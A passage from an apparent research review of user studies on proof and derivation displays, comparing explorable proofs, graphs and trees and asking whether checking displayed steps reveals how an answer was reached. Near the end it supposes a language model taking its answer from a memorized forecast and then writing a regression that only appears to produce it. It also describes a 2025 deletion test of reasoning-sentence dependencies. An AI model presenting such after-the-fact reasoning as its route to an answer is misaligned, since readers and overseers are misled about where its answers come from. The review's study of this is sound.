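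The students also had to put the shuffled steps of a proof back in order, and the explorable proofs did not help with this. Students put 59.0% of the steps in the right position after using them and 63.9% after using the chatbot, which is not a significant difference. With both tools, more than 90% of pairs of steps were in the right order relative to each other, which left little room for improvement on a task where one might have expected the dependency links to help most.

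The examples probably helped more than the dependency links. Students looked at an average of 10.8 examples with the explorable proofs, but asked the chatbot an average of only 2.8 questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest that students may have done better because they could try examples quickly. Of the 12 students whose sessions they could analyse, 10 opened the dependency links at least once. Students rated the links as useful, but slightly less useful than the worked examples. No group had the links without the examples, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of displaying the proof's structure.

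All the proofs in this study were correct, so it shows that students learned more about a valid proof but not whether they would have noticed an invalid one. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that readers might trust a wrong worked example too much because a formal proof lies behind it.

### Different tasks, and small derivations

| Study | Participants | Size | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
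| Zhou and colleagues | 125 undergraduates | 4 to 7 steps | Find a planted error | Interactive displays beat plain text; graph not clearly best |
| Borgwardt and colleagues | 16 students who knew some logic | 10 statements in one short proof | Explain and rate proofs | Short proofs rated easier |
| Alrabbaa and colleagues, third study | 173 people online | 4 proofs, with 3 questions each | Answer questions about proofs | Trees ranked higher; no difference in scores |
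| Alrabbaa and colleagues, Evee | 10 specialists | Varied | Compare pairs of proofs | Preferences depended on the proof |
| Méndez and colleagues | 14 students | Maps of 10, 100 and 500 places | Repair a program, find routes | Rated easier than imagined without the tools |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | 16 students | Up to 8 steps | Describe proofs, answer questions | Better answers; no gain in ordering steps |

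People generally liked graphs, trees and interactive displays, but their preferences are a poor guide to whether they understood more. In the study with 173 people, participants preferred trees but did no better with them. Kambhamettu and colleagues cite an earlier case in which students liked a set of annotated video proofs called e-Proofs, but their measured comprehension didn't improve.

The clearest conflict is between the school mathematics study, where people did better with an interactive graph than with plain text, and the study of logical proofs, where they did no better with an interactive tree than with static text. The difficulty of the material may explain the difference. An undergraduate can check any single step of the bathroom problem, so a display that makes the steps easier to find and compare saves work. Most of the people who read the proofs about woals and luxis couldn't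 reliably check a single step, and rearranging the steps wouldn't change that. The graph's colours and its summary of the numbers may also explain the difference, since the logical trees had no close equivalent.

Among the studies that state the size of their derivations, none tested people on one much larger than ten statements or eight steps. The graph for FRANK's forecast for 54 African countries would have 597 nodes. Nobody can safely extrapolate from results on seven-step derivations to a graph of that size, especially since the user of a large graph has to decide which parts to open, whereas everyone in the school mathematics study could read everything in about a minute.

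The studies that compared displays also used only derivations without failed branches, either single lines of argument or proof trees. They therefore don't show whether people can use a full inference graph, which includes abandoned steps and missing lookups. None of these studies compared a proof with a bare list of its premises. Alrabbaa and colleagues suggest that comparison for future work and expect it to show a larger effect than comparing trees with text.

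Checking the leaves was also unusually easy, because the width of the bathroom was in the question, next to the solution. To check a population figure in FRANK's graph, a reader has to look it up elsewhere.

### Finding an error is not finding the cause

A person who checks every displayed step can find errors in the steps but can't tell whether the system used them to get its answer. For example, if a language model took its answer from a memorized forecast for a country and only then wrote out a regression, a reader might find a mistake in the regression without learning where the answer came from.

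*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) approaches this second problem by finding out which sentences in a model's reasoning depend on which. The researchers delete one earlier sentence at a time, have the model write a later sentence again, and rate how similar the new version's meaning is to the original's. A rating of 2 or lower means that the deleted sentence influenced the later one, and 8 or higher means that it did not. They leave out the unclear cases in between.

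Researchers can compare readers' impressions with the resulting list of dependencies, and the paper's title states its conclusion about those impressions. As in other deletion tests, the deleted information may still be present in another sentence. The method also doesn't test the sentence immediately before the one in question, where a reader would often look first.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment could not test whether participants understood how a model had reached its answer. The errors came from a dataset, and a language model then turned the prepared solutions into the four displays. There was no original run in which these steps had produced the answer, so participants could have found every planted error without learning anything about how a model solves such problems.
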